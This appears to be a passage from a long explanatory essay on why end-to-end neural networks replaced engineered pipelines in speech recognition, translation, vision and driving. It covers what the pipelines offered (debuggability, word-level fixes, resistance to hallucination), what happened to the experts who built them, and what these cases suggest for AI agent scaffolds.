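If m labelled examples contain no misses, then with probability 1 − δ each detector's miss probability P(zₜ) is at most 4 ln(T/δ)/m. With two detectors, 100,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and c = 1.1, each detector misses at most 0.015% of vehicles, so both miss the same one at most about once in 38 million. Testing the whole car to that standard would take tens of millions of examples. Each additional detector multiplies the bound by another small number, so the advantage is exponential in the number of detectors.

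The bound depends heavily on c. A test in which neither detector misses anything can't show whether their misses would coincide. If rain makes the radar miss half of the vehicles that the camera misses, the bound rises to about one in 14,000, no better than testing the whole system would give.

The argument also assumes that the car has a negligible chance of failing when every module works. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a tyre exploding. But such failures also include those in situations that nobody designed a module for, and unusual situations were the main weakness of modular driving systems.

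The paper's summary refers to training examples, but the calculation is about checking a finished system. Shashua's later paper with Wies and Levine, *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022), describes it as a result about verification. The calculation also doesn't require engineers to train the detectors separately. They could train them together and still measure each one, provided its output stayed readable. The calculation is a good argument for redundancy and for intermediate results that people can check, but a much weaker one against end-to-end training.

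### How many examples training needs

More recent theory addresses training directly and finds a smaller gap between learning with and without the intermediate steps. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that applies one rule T times in a row, as a language model does when it writes out its reasoning. If the examples show only final answers, the number needed can grow in proportion to T. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) proves that the number does not grow with T if the examples also show the steps. So a task with 100 steps might need up to about 100 times as many examples when the steps are left out. That increase is large but not exponential.

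A traditional pipeline applies a different rule at each stage. In that case, Joshi and colleagues find that the number of examples needed for learning grows roughly in proportion to the number of stages, even when the examples show every step.

These results cover only the number of examples needed, not the computation needed to learn from them, which can be a far bigger obstacle. Wies and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some tasks no efficient method trained only on final answers can do noticeably better than guessing. A simple network can learn the same tasks efficiently when the examples include intermediate labels. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) notes that the difficulty arises even with quite simple models. The final answers may contain enough information, but no known method can extract it in a reasonable time.

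### Where joint training stalls

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah showed the difficulty in an experiment. Each input was a set of k small pictures, each containing one straight line that sloped up or down. The task was to say whether the number of downward lines was odd or even. One network scored each picture, and a second combined the scores.

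When training used only the final answer, the system learned the task for one or two pictures but made no progress with three or more, even after 20,000 training steps. When training also used the correct slope of each picture, 2,500 steps were enough for every number of pictures tested.

Training fails because the gradients from different examples nearly cancel. Changing the slope of one line always reverses the final answer, but whether the answer changes from odd to even or from even to odd depends on the other lines, which the network cannot yet recognise. Suppose it guesses each slope correctly 55% of the time and the second stage multiplies the scores, counting up as +1 and down as −1. The useful part of the gradient then shrinks tenfold with every extra picture (0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1), while the random part stays the same size.

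Glasmachers found that each module added to a chain of copying modules made training take about ten times longer. Glasmachers also attached copying modules to a digit recogniser that was about 99.3% accurate by itself. With two extra modules, only three of ten runs learned to recognise all ten digits, and with four, none learned anything.

In his other experiment, a simulated robot had to plan five moves ahead. One module learned to predict what each move would do, and another learned to choose the moves. Training them together worked in 47 of 100 runs. In the rest, the robot learned to turn in place, which avoided penalties. Each module learned without trouble when the other was already correct, so Glasmachers suggested training the predictor first.

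He called his examples "somewhat contrived", and the line-counting task is extreme too, because a partly correct solution earns almost nothing. In speech and translation, a network that gets one more word right scores slightly better, so training can make progress from the start.

### Extra objectives and pretraining

In the experiment with lines, both versions used the same network design and differed only in the training objective. The result therefore supports adding intermediate labels more than it supports building separate stages. An objective like this, which scores an intermediate result or a related task alongside the final one, is called an auxiliary loss. Engineers use auxiliary losses widely, including the CTC objective in attention-based speech recognisers and KataGo's extra predictions about the game.

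Pretraining can also supply the missing steps. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, trained a transformer on another odd-or-even task, with 50 bits. A quarter of the training examples worked through the bits one at a time, and the rest gave only the answer. After about ten million examples, the model's most likely response was still a short guess. But when it sampled its responses at random, it wrote out the steps about a quarter of the time, and those responses were correct.

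Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct final answers. Worked responses started as 25% of all responses. All of them earned the reward, but only half of the guesses did, so worked responses made up 40% of the rewarded ones. If each round of training reproduces the mix rewarded in the previous round, their share then rises to 57% and 73%. In the experiment, accuracy quickly reached 100%.

Easy examples can help in a similar way. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied a very small transformer that had to follow a chain of links to its end and was rewarded only for the right endpoint. They proved that it learns to go link by link if enough examples start near the end. Without those examples, training on long chains becomes infeasible.

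Pretraining is consistent with the theory because the negative results apply to networks that start untrained and learn only from final answers, and few large systems now learn that way. Training still has to include the intermediate steps or the easy cases, but these can come from ordinary text rather than from labels that engineers collect for each stage.

### Andrew Ng's forecast

In *Machine Learning Yearning*, a draft textbook written while the outcome was still uncertain, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng (2018) endorsed the end-to-end approach for speech recognition but was "skeptical" about using it for self-driving cars. He judged each case by whether a developer has plenty of labelled data for "both ends" of the system, the input and the output. With little data, he argued, hand-engineered parts supply knowledge that the network can't learn.

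He was right about speech, and Google released its first end-to-end product a year later. But the amount of data required was less fixed than his reasoning might suggest. According to notes on his course, *What is end-to-end deep learning?*, the traditional pipeline suits a dataset of 3,000 hours of speech. An end-to-end system later set a record on telephone speech after training on 300 hours. Better training methods lowered the requirement, as they did in translation.

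Ng doubted that end-to-end learning would suit driving because he expected too few examples pairing inputs with outputs. His doubt has held up better than his reason. Waymo, which has by far the longest driverless record, still rejects a single network without independent checks, although Tesla has sold one for supervised driving since 2024. But driving has plenty of data for both inputs and outputs. Ng's test was whether there were enough pairs, whereas the problem with the 30 million examples that trained Waymo's ChauffeurNet was that so few showed a recovery from a mistake. The pipeline Ng sketched has not lasted either. It had separate detectors for cars and pedestrians and a planner that might involve no learning, but Waymo now trains its modules together.

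Ng at least gave a reason why fields might differ. In the talk *Science and Engineering for Learning Robots* (2021), a Google researcher argued the opposite from the same successes: "it's worked for other domains, so why shouldn't it work for robotics?" The speaker's stronger argument was that nobody could write rules for everything that can go wrong while spreading jam on toast, down to the crust at the end of the loaf. That is a good reason to expect learning to replace hand-written rules, but it doesn't show that one network has to do the whole job. Stockfish, for example, replaced its hand-written evaluation with a learned one but still uses search.

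## What engineered pipelines offered that end-to-end systems gave up

Replacing a pipeline with a single network usually reduced errors, but it took away abilities that error rates don't measure. With a pipeline, engineers could look for the stage that had failed, correct one word by editing a file, and improve the system using text alone. Pipelines also tended to fail in ways users could see. Developers have since recovered most of the ability to add words and learn from text. It is still hard to trace an error to its cause or to stop a network from inventing fluent text.

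### Finding the faulty stage

When a classical speech recogniser produced the wrong name, an engineer could check whether the phones (speech sounds) were wrong, the dictionary lacked the right pronunciation, or the word-sequence model scored another word higher. *No Need for a Lexicon?* (Sainath, Prabhavalkar and colleagues, 2017) compared two versions of a Google recogniser that differed mainly in whether they had these separate parts. Both used an attention network, which output letters in one version and, in the other, phones that a separate dictionary and word-sequence model turned into words.

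The version that predicted phones (speech sounds) wrote "Chris Miles" for "Chris Moyles", an error the researchers could trace to its hand-made dictionary. It also wrote "AZ Metallica songs" for "easy Metallica songs", because it chose between similar-sounding words only after the network had finished. The version that predicted letters made fewer errors on voice searches (8.0% against 8.6%), but it had no dictionary entry for the researchers to check when it wrote "Charles Lindberg" for "Charles Lindbergh".

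Probing recovers some of this information. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) probed OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper and found that its encoder's internal numbers contain clear signs of whether it will write text for a recording without speech. Shifting those numbers while Whisper large-v3 was running cut the share of such recordings with invented text from 87% to 27%, but slightly reduced its accuracy on real speech.

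Detection is less reliable when someone is speaking. In *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), people marked invented words in transcripts of difficult clips from company earnings calls. The best detector, which used numbers from three layers of Whisper's decoder, caught 58.5% of the transcripts with invented text, and 53.9% of its alarms were correct. It still did better than two language models that could compare each transcript with the correct one.

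A probe like this can indicate that a transcript is unreliable, but it doesn't show why. Readable extra outputs, such as the object lists in Waymo's cars, give more detail, though the network may have based its decision on other information.

### Correcting a single word

If a classical speech recogniser kept missing a new product name, an engineer could add the name and its pronunciation to the dictionary within minutes. An end-to-end network has no dictionary to edit, and it does worst on rare words. *How to Recognize New Words* (Huber and Waibel, 2026) reports that Whisper large-v2 got 48% of rare words and 5% of other words wrong on a set of YouTube recordings.

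The usual remedy is name biasing, which gives the recogniser a list of likely words when it is used. Google's phone recogniser did this by raising the scores of listed phrases during its search. *Deep context* (Pundak, Sainath and colleagues, 2018) instead made the list an input to the network. A second encoder turns each phrase into a vector, and attention chooses among the vectors and a "none of these" option. The lists used in training were random phrases from the transcripts, so later lists can include names the network has never seen.

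The table gives word error rates on synthetic spoken requests.

| Request | Average phrases on the list | No list | Raised scores | List inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call a contact | 75 | 28.0% | 17.7% | 7.9% |
| Play a song | 303 | 18.7% | 9.4% | 6.9% |
| Talk to a chatbot | 3,255 | 10.8% | 5.2% | 14.0% |

When the built-in list held thousands of phrases, the recogniser performed worse than with no list. Pundak and colleagues suspected that phrases such as "talking pal" and "talkative ai" had vectors too similar to tell apart. They then restricted the network to phrases whose openings matched the text so far, and raised the phrases' scores during search. Together, these changes cut the error rate to 5.6%, still slightly higher than with raised scores alone.

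Newer recognisers built on language models accept a list in the prompt but have the same difficulty. Huber and Waibel compared three of them to a version of Whisper with a dedicated biasing component. The table shows error rates on the rare words in the YouTube recordings.

| Recogniser | No list | Only the words spoken | Those words and 250 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 with biasing | 48.1% | 5.7% | 6.7% |
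| Qwen3-ASR | 56.8% | 24.5% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 51.6% | 5.1% | 27.0% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 60.2% | 4.2% | 27.9% |

The main side effect is that the recogniser writes listed names that nobody said. On earnings calls, giving the biased Whisper 250 irrelevant names raised its error rate on names from 18.7% to 29.0%. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) notes that researchers have known of this problem since the earliest systems, and that Google's documentation warns customers about it. Huber and Waibel reduced the problem in the prompted models by having Qwen3-Omni first check whether each listed word was in the recording, but this adds a stage.

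In *Context Biasing for Pronunciation-Orthography Mismatch in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), a recogniser given a list of exactly the rare words in each recording still missed 94 of 1,360 words at least twice. A pronunciation dictionary can help when a name's spelling is a poor guide to its sound. *Class LM and word mapping for contextual biasing in End-to-End ASR* (2020) uses a dictionary left over from older recognisers to find common words that sound like a rare name, so that the network can recognise the name through an easier spelling. For speech synthesis, *Neural Lexicon Reader* (2021) lets a network look words up in a dictionary, so a developer can correct a pronunciation after training.

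Translators have a similar need, because a company may require one fixed translation for each technical term. An engineer could add that translation to a phrase table and give it a high score. With a neural translator, a program can reject every candidate that lacks the required term. The term then always appears, but the search is slower and may insert "valve" where the sentence needs "valves". In 2019 Georgiana Dinu and colleagues at Amazon instead trained a network on sentences with the required translations written beside the source words. This raised the use of required terms from roughly three quarters to more than nine tenths without slowing translation, but the network could still ignore a term.

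These methods let engineers quickly fix translations of names and terms again. They don't help when a network regularly mistranslates a certain kind of clause, because fixing that usually requires more training.

### Fluent text with no basis in the input

In 2017, Koehn and Knowles compared phrase-based and neural translation, including on subjects far from the systems' training data. One test sentence was German for "Look around you." A phrase-based system trained on medical text produced "Schaue by dich around", which any reader would see was wrong. The neural system trained on the same text produced the title of a European medicines document, and another neural system, trained on the Koran, produced "Take heed of your own souls."

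The old designs limited this kind of error. A phrase-based decoder kept track of which source words it had translated, so it could not simply abandon the sentence. In a typical classical recogniser, every phone had three states lasting at least 10 milliseconds each, so a sentence of 40 phones needed at least 1.2 seconds of sound. It could still mistake noise for words, but it could not add a paragraph to the transcript of a short recording. An attention decoder has no such built-in limit.

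*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) measured the problem in 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers ran the recordings through Whisper twice in spring 2023 and checked by hand any extra text that changed between runs. They found invented passages in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl.

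The two runs produced 312 transcripts with invented text, and Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of them harmful. Some described violence, while others contained made-up names, illnesses or website addresses. The rate of invented text was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others, probably because speakers with aphasia pause longer and Whisper inserts text in the silences. The true rates may be higher, since the method missed any invented text that was identical in both runs.

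When the researchers retested the 187 recordings in December 2023, Whisper invented text in only 12. Speech services from five other companies invented text in none of them, and the researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. The comparison was unfair to Whisper because the researchers had chosen these recordings after Whisper failed on them, and the other services might have failed on different ones.

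Barański and colleagues have since found that all seven speech recognisers they tested, three of them made by NVIDIA, produced invented text. The rates ranged from 21% to 44%, but they had chosen clips on which the recognisers disagreed, so ordinary rates would be far lower. Over half the inventions were stock phrases such as "thank you". A language model rated more than a quarter of each recogniser's inventions as severe enough to change the meaning.

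How often speech recognisers built on language models invent text depends mostly on the audio. Six recent recognisers tested in *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) invented text in about 0.01% of English benchmark recordings, but in 0.3% to 1.8% of recordings where people switched between languages. The rate reached 20% on noisy telephone calls in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026). Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR wrote text for about 25% of recordings that contained only noise, according to *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026).

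Training can reduce these errors. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cut invented text on recordings with no speech by over 80% without making Whisper less accurate on speech. Developers can also add a stage outside the network, as Waymo does with its validation layer for driving. They can put a separate speech detector in front of the recogniser, or delete stock phrases afterwards using a list like the one in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), although such a list can't catch an invented diagnosis.

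*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) warns that Whisper's faults can spread because developers train other speech recognisers on its transcripts, but the faults don't always spread in full. *Calm-Whisper* cites evidence that Distil-Whisper, which was trained this way, hallucinates less than Whisper on long recordings.

In 2018 Katherine Lee and colleagues at Google showed that adding a single word to a source sentence could make a network produce an unrelated translation, and that more varied training data made this rarer. Recent figures, such as Tencent's count of everyday translations that omitted or added something, make it hard to separate completely invented translations from minor slips.

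### Learning from text alone

Engineers could adapt a classical speech recogniser from phone messages to audiobooks by training a new word-sequence model on books and swapping it in. An end-to-end network stores information about sounds and likely words in the same weights, so engineers can't simply replace the word-sequence part.

"Night" and "knight" sound the same. If "night" is 50 times as common in the network's training transcripts, the network's internal language model will rate it about 50 times as probable. In a collection of medieval stories, "knight" might be ten times as common as "night". Adding a language model trained on those stories reduces the odds to 5 to 1 in favour of "night", so the recogniser still writes "night".

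Meng, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2020), in *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition*, corrected for this by subtracting the internal preference:

score(C) = log P(C | X) + λ · log P_new(C) − μ · log P_internal(C)

Here C is a candidate transcript, X is the sound, and λ and μ are weights that engineers tune. With both weights set to 1, the subtraction cancels the 50-to-1 preference for "night", and "knight" is favored 10 to 1. To estimate the internal model, Meng and colleagues set the network's acoustic information to zero and recorded which words it still predicted.

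Tests of the method used Microsoft recognisers trained on 30,000 hours of speech that included no audiobooks, and a new language model trained on over 800 million words of books.

| Word error rate on audiobooks | Transducer | Attention model |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser alone | 8.97% | 8.61% |
| With the new language model | 7.53% | 5.33% |
| With the internal model subtracted as well | 6.36% | 4.87% |

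On dictation like the speech in its training data, the transducer improved less, from 16.16% to 14.70%. The estimates are also rough. The transducer's internal model was about as uncertain as a choice among 99 equally likely word fragments, and the attention model's as a choice among 797, compared with about 30 for an ordinary language model trained on the same transcripts. Tsunoo, Kashiwagi and colleagues (2022), in *Residual Language Model for End-to-end Speech Recognition*, add that the subtraction complicates recognition, so they instead train one model to represent the difference between the new and internal models.

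Developers can also turn the new text into training recordings, either with synthetic speech or by joining words cut from existing recordings, as Li describes. Recognisers that use a pretrained language model as their decoder have since made the loss much less important, because most of the network learns from text before it processes any speech.

### Were the pipelines so easy to understand?

Defenders of end-to-end systems can reply that the old pipelines were also hard to understand. Prabhavalkar and colleagues point out that speech pipelines involved phone inventories, pronunciation dictionaries, rules for grouping sounds, procedures for unknown words and several rounds of training. An engineer could inspect each part, but the parts affected one another. A semantic role labeller did worse overall with a better pruning stage, and a less accurate speech transcript could produce a better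 translation. In the Arabic speech system built from more than 30 hybrids, finding the cause of one wrong word could have meant searching through all of them.

Even the small pipeline that Sainath and colleagues built needed careful adjustment. Its error rate depended heavily on the weight given to the word-sequence model. Making the network mark the end of every word also raised the error rate from 9.7% to 10.2%.

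Better accuracy also removed many errors that engineers would otherwise have needed to find and fix. Sainath and colleagues trained both versions of their recogniser on the same speech in five varieties of English. On Indian English, the phone version got 31.6% of words wrong and the letter version 18.4%. An engineer could have corrected any one pronunciation in the dictionary within minutes, but closing that gap by hand would have taken a great many corrections.

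## What happened to the experts who built the pipelines

Specialists built the pronunciation dictionaries, image features and parsers in the old pipelines, and some of them had spent most of their careers on a single stage. Andrew Ng said in an online course that some disciplines found end-to-end learning hard to accept because it bypassed steps on which people had written many papers, though he gave no figures. Sociologists, language researchers and a journalist have since asked people in these fields about the change, but most of the people they asked had stayed.

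### The linguists who left first

Many of the specialists whom neural networks displaced had earlier displaced other experts. At IBM, Frederick Jelinek led a speech recognition group that estimated probabilities from recordings and text instead of relying on linguists' rules. He is famous for a remark about firing linguists, but its exact wording is uncertain. In the popular version, on Wikiquote's *Fred Jelinek* page, the recogniser improves "every time I fire a linguist". The page also cites a textbook that gives Jelinek's own recollection, in which the linguist leaves rather than being fired: "Anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up."

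In a mailing-list post titled *Outsiders' views of the value of linguistics*, Cox (2010) traces the remark to a 1988 paper by Jelinek that may never have appeared in print. Jelinek discussed it in a 2004 prize lecture, published as *Some of my Best Friends are Linguists* (2005).

The remark was a joke, but other researchers remember the same change. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 natural language processing researchers and compared their memories with counts from the field's published papers. The older researchers recalled a small community that judged a program by whether it did something no machine had done before. In the 1990s, statistical methods displaced rule-based ones, and researchers began competing for the best score on shared tests. One interviewee knew linguists who had left the field because its focus on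 machine learning alienated them.

Some interviewees also blamed the tests for holding back neural networks until about 2011, because funders had little patience for methods that did not score well immediately. Once networks began to score well, results on the same kind of test became evidence against the statisticians' hand-designed features.

### Computer vision before and after 2012

Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *La revanche des neurones* ("The revenge of the neurons"), combined citation data with interviews of three French researchers who took part in the revival of neural networks. One of them, a vision researcher, described the meeting in October 2012 where the field's leaders heard about AlexNet's result. In this account, they were stunned because the network had made ten years of careful tuning worthless. They listed things it would not be able to do and asked whether it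 would still work if the image moved.

The researcher was on the winning side, told the story more than five years later, and got the error rates slightly wrong, so the story is better evidence of the mood at the time than of exactly what people said.

Another interviewee, who had worked on speech, handwriting, text and social data, said that in each field people had built their knowledge into systems and large amounts of data had then displaced it. Researchers who had designed features now designed networks, choosing the number of layers and the connections between them largely by trial and error. Programmers and data scientists could now enter a field that had been difficult to join. One established researcher found the new papers frightening and felt too old for them.

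The interviews also give good reasons for the earlier doubts about neural networks. One researcher estimated that only five laboratories in the world could train them, and said their own lab could not. SVMs, the usual classifiers in the old vision pipelines, appeared in 1992 and did very well on the small datasets of the time. They also had the mathematical advantage of convexity, which means that the error an SVM minimises is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Training can therefore reliably reach the best solution. A neural network's error has many dips, and training may stop in a poor one.

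In 2007 Yann LeCun, who had built the cheque reader, argued that if a method works and the theory cannot explain why, the theory is inadequate. But he did not yet have overwhelming evidence. His early work on postcodes used 9,298 handwritten digits. Networks later worked well on a collection of 60,000, but the results did not persuade researchers to give up SVMs. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million photographs and ran on graphics processors, which researchers had shown in 2009 could train a network up to 70 times faster.

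Some of the hostility had little to do with evidence. One interviewee recalled that nobody wanted to have lunch with LeCun when he visited their laboratory, and that a paper on neural networks had almost no chance of acceptance until about 2010. These rejections probably helped prolong the doubts, because researchers had little reason to learn a technique they could not publish, so fewer produced results that might have changed reviewers' minds.

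### What language researchers believed in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of natural language processing (NLP) researchers conducted in May and June 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The analysis covers 327 respondents, about 5% of the researchers who had recently published at least two papers at the field's main venues. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements and estimated how many of their colleagues would agree with each one.

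| Statement | Agreed | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods will be enough to solve practically any important language problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| Researchers should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some real sense | 51% | 49% |

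A large majority of respondents doubted that scale would be enough, but they thought the field was almost evenly divided. Half also expected some important problems to require explicit linguistic structure, such as word senses or grammatical relations. The sample was not representative, since 58% of respondents were in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main association. Many had also heard about the survey on Twitter.

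The expectation about linguistic structure has held up poorly so far, because most applications now work without a parser. A single important problem that needed such structure would still confirm it. It is harder to say who was right about scale. Larger models became far more capable, but developers also changed how they trained them, and the statement about scale covered only methods that were already established.

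### How quickly people changed their minds

Most experts in vision and translation switched to end-to-end learning within about two years of the first strong results. They would have resisted for much longer if concern for their careers had been the main obstacle. Speech companies took longer to switch, but they had practical reasons to wait.

Some sceptics changed their minds when they tested the new systems themselves. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former language researchers for an oral history. One of them, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts, got access to OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and gave it logic questions to try to show that it had only memorised text. After several attempts, he had to tell colleagues that it was "much more than a party trick".

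Others had misjudged the transformer when it appeared in 2017. Thomas McCoy, now at Yale, remembers a research team dismissing it as a "flash in the pan". Ray Mooney of the University of Texas still considers it the wrong model of how language works, but says he did not realise how well it would do with enough data. That was a reasonable mistake, because the evidence for the transformer then came mainly from translation and nobody had trained one on nearly as much text as GPT-3 later used.

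Ng's explanation therefore best fits the years before 2012, when reviewers rejected work on neural networks and few laboratories could train them. It fits later years less well, because many pipeline builders also helped build the replacements. Jinyu Li of Microsoft, for example, defended hybrid speech recognisers in 2020 while working on end-to-end ones.

### How many left

None of these studies counts how many researchers changed subject or left. According to Gururaja and colleagues, the number of people publishing at the main language conferences and journals rose from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022. With 25-fold growth, most of the older specialists could have left without the total falling. Gururaja and colleagues interviewed only people with at least three publications, and they acknowledge that this leaves out those who gave up early. They also cite a study of why authors joined and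 left the field, but its data stop in 2008.

Citation data from Cardon and colleagues can't fill the gap. By their measure, work on neural networks overtook older symbolic AI, such as expert systems, in the mid-1990s, just as the revival's leaders were struggling to publish. The comparison leaves out the main rivals of neural networks in that period, SVMs and hand-designed image features, because they don't count as symbolic AI. It also counts papers rather than people.

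The oral history gives a few individual cases. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried GPT-3 on the subjects of recent students' dissertations and concluded that five years of a student's work might now take only a month to reproduce. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, some doctoral students formed support groups. Liam Dugan, then a student at the University of Pennsylvania, says nobody he knew quit, but some became cynical and did as little as possible.

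Company researchers had less time to adjust. Nazneen Rajani worked at Hugging Face, which distributes AI models and software. A few days after a conference in December 2022, Rajani's manager said the company had fired part of its research team. The remaining researchers could either train new base models or teach existing ones to follow instructions.

### What they worked on next

Many of the experts who stayed kept their subject but changed what they did. The researchers Gururaja and colleagues interviewed described a cycle. After a breakthrough, researchers rush to apply the new method to every task, which produces easy papers for a while. When the easy results run out, more of them study the method's faults, such as its biases, cost and need for data.

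People who know the old pipeline have an advantage in this second phase because they know which cases used to be difficult. Philipp Koehn, for example, helped design phrase-based translation and later measured where neural translation failed.

Evaluation also became a larger part of the experts' work. Yejin Choi, now at Stanford, spent much of 2024 studying the limits of language models after finding that the latest GPT models were bad at multiplying three- or four-digit numbers. Sam Bowman, who had checked results for a benchmark leaderboard while at New York University, joined Anthropic. Julian Michael, first author of the 2022 survey, went on to run a safety, evaluation and alignment lab at Scale AI.

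Interviewees told Gururaja and colleagues that the field had once undervalued the work of choosing and preparing data but increasingly respected it. Rajani was among the first to obtain data for an open version of ChatGPT, wrote instructions for building one, and later raised money for a company.

Languages other than English still needed specialists. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India describes an early plan to let language models work in English and put a translator in front of them. This cascade has a familiar weakness. A translator can put a maths problem about two children dividing a key lime pie into Hindi, but most people in India don't know what a key lime pie is. Bali became more interested in making the model itself understand such cultural differences.

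These careers probably make the change look easier than it was, because a journalist is more likely to find a professor or a company founder than someone who left research.

### Fewer methods and fewer owners

The new methods made some research much easier. Interviewees told Gururaja and colleagues that new students used to need about six months to get started but now need a few weeks, because everyone shares the same software and pretrained models.

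But research that doesn't fit those tools has become harder to do by comparison. In 2021, 46.7% of papers in the field's main archive cited BERT. Only two other papers had ever reached 20% in a single year. Citing BERT doesn't mean using it, but no earlier method had been so dominant. One interviewee said that anyone who tries to break with the current approach gets bad reviews, much as supporters of neural networks did before 2010.

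Researchers also worry about depending on a few companies. In the 2022 survey, 74% of respondents said private firms had too much influence on the field, as did 58% of those who worked in industry. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 without releasing the model, so outsiders could test it but not examine how it worked. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen considered making another benchmark at the time but decided it would amount to "product testing for free".

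One industry researcher compared the largest models to the Large Hadron Collider, which most physicists could never build but many can use. Gururaja and colleagues point out that the collider, unlike these models, is a public project. In 2024 the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released a fully open language model, OLMo. Researchers can look for the causes of its behaviour in its training data, but most university laboratories have fewer resources than the institute, and few could train such a model themselves.

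## What these cases predict for AI agents and where the comparison fails

In speech, vision and translation, learned networks took over work that specialists had designed by hand. The same may happen to the scaffold that engineers write for AI agents, which many papers call a harness. Laboratories now train models by reinforcement learning on whole tasks, which can teach a model to plan, choose tools and check results without a program that directs these steps.

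### What corresponds to what

In the comparison, the scaffold stands for the pipeline, and a model that learned from whole tasks stands for the end-to-end system.

| Older fields | AI agents |
|---|---|
| Stage | A planning prompt, a router, a memory store, a check |
| Intermediate representation | A written plan, a summary of earlier steps |
| Final error | The reward for completing the task |
| End-to-end training | Reinforcement learning on whole tasks |

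Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, a survey of agent research, put the contrast into symbols. Let π_θ be the model's policy, meaning the probabilities with which a model with weights θ chooses its actions. In a pipeline agent, hand-written logic determines what becomes of the model's choice:

a = f_pipeline(π_θ)

In what they call a model-native agent, the model's policy is the whole agent's policy:

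π_agent ≡ π_θ

No working agent fits the second definition exactly, because some program outside the model has to run the commands that the model writes.

Agents also differ from the older fields in that they start with a large learned network at their centre, and an agent's planner, memory manager and checker are often that same model with different prompts. In this respect, an agent resembles a voice cascade more than a phrase-based translator. In object detection, most of the gain in accuracy came from the first learned network, and absorbing the other stages added little. If agents follow that precedent, absorbing the scaffold should improve them less than the language model itself did, although training on whole tasks can also teach abilities that no scaffold supplied.

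### Sutton's lesson and the replies to it

The best-known argument for expecting the scaffold to disappear predates today's agents. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a breakthrough comes from a method that uses much more computation through search or learning.

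Sutton's essay, however, argues against building human knowledge into a system, not against dividing the system into stages. The winners in its speech example are hidden Markov models, which were part of the classical pipeline, and its chess example is a program that won by search. A scaffold that lets a model try many solutions would therefore fit Sutton's lesson, but one that contains a programmer's theory of how to debug software would not.

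Sang and colleagues apply the idea to agents. They argue that planning moved into the model with OpenAI's o1 and tool use with its o3, and that memory is following. They expect the transition to last from 2025 to 2027. They quote the opposite view from industry, that working agents are "90% engineering, 10% intelligence", and reply that web applications once needed hand-coding too. But by their own account, web engineering became standardised rather than unnecessary, so the example supports a weaker claim than theirs.

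Brooks, a roboticist, replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that people had designed convolutional networks to recognise an object anywhere in a picture. People also choose the training data and encode what they want in its labels. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to count only the human work that had disappeared.

Recent agents give Brooks some support. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Helix*, trained a single model to operate a desktop computer with both mouse clicks and code. This required building a system that sets up realistic desktops, generates tasks and writes a program to check each result. When they began reinforcement learning, the model used more and more code and its performance fell. They believe this happened because code actions are much longer than clicks and so dominated the training signal, and they changed the training method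 to count each action equally. Human design had moved from the agent to its training, as Brooks predicted. But the checking programs accept any route to the right final state, so people specified the goal and left the method to the model, which is close to what Sutton recommends.

Brooks's economic argument has held up less well. He expected ever-larger training runs to become impractical because chips were improving more slowly, but Sang and colleagues estimate that computing power grows by a factor of three to four each year.

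Some engineers draw the opposite lesson from self-driving cars. In the talk *Agents are Robots Too*, based partly on work at Waymo, Jesse Hu (2025) described the job as 1% model and 99% everything else. The figures are illustrative, and Hu's company sells training data for coding agents. Much of the 99% is simulation, monitoring and training software, which a model-native agent needs just as much. Hu's argument is therefore a good reason to expect plenty of engineering work, but a weaker reason to expect hand-written planning steps to survive.

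Another problem with Sutton's evidence is that he chose "some of the most prominent" examples. Suppose engineers tried to replace 30 pipelines and succeeded with 10, but people now remember all the successes and only two of the failures. The success rate among the remembered cases would be 83% (10 of 12), while the true rate would be 33%. Failures are also hard to count because some are temporary. Most of the field saw neural networks for vision as a failure until 2012. The older cases are therefore a better guide to how replacement happens than to how likely it is.

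### Hybrids first

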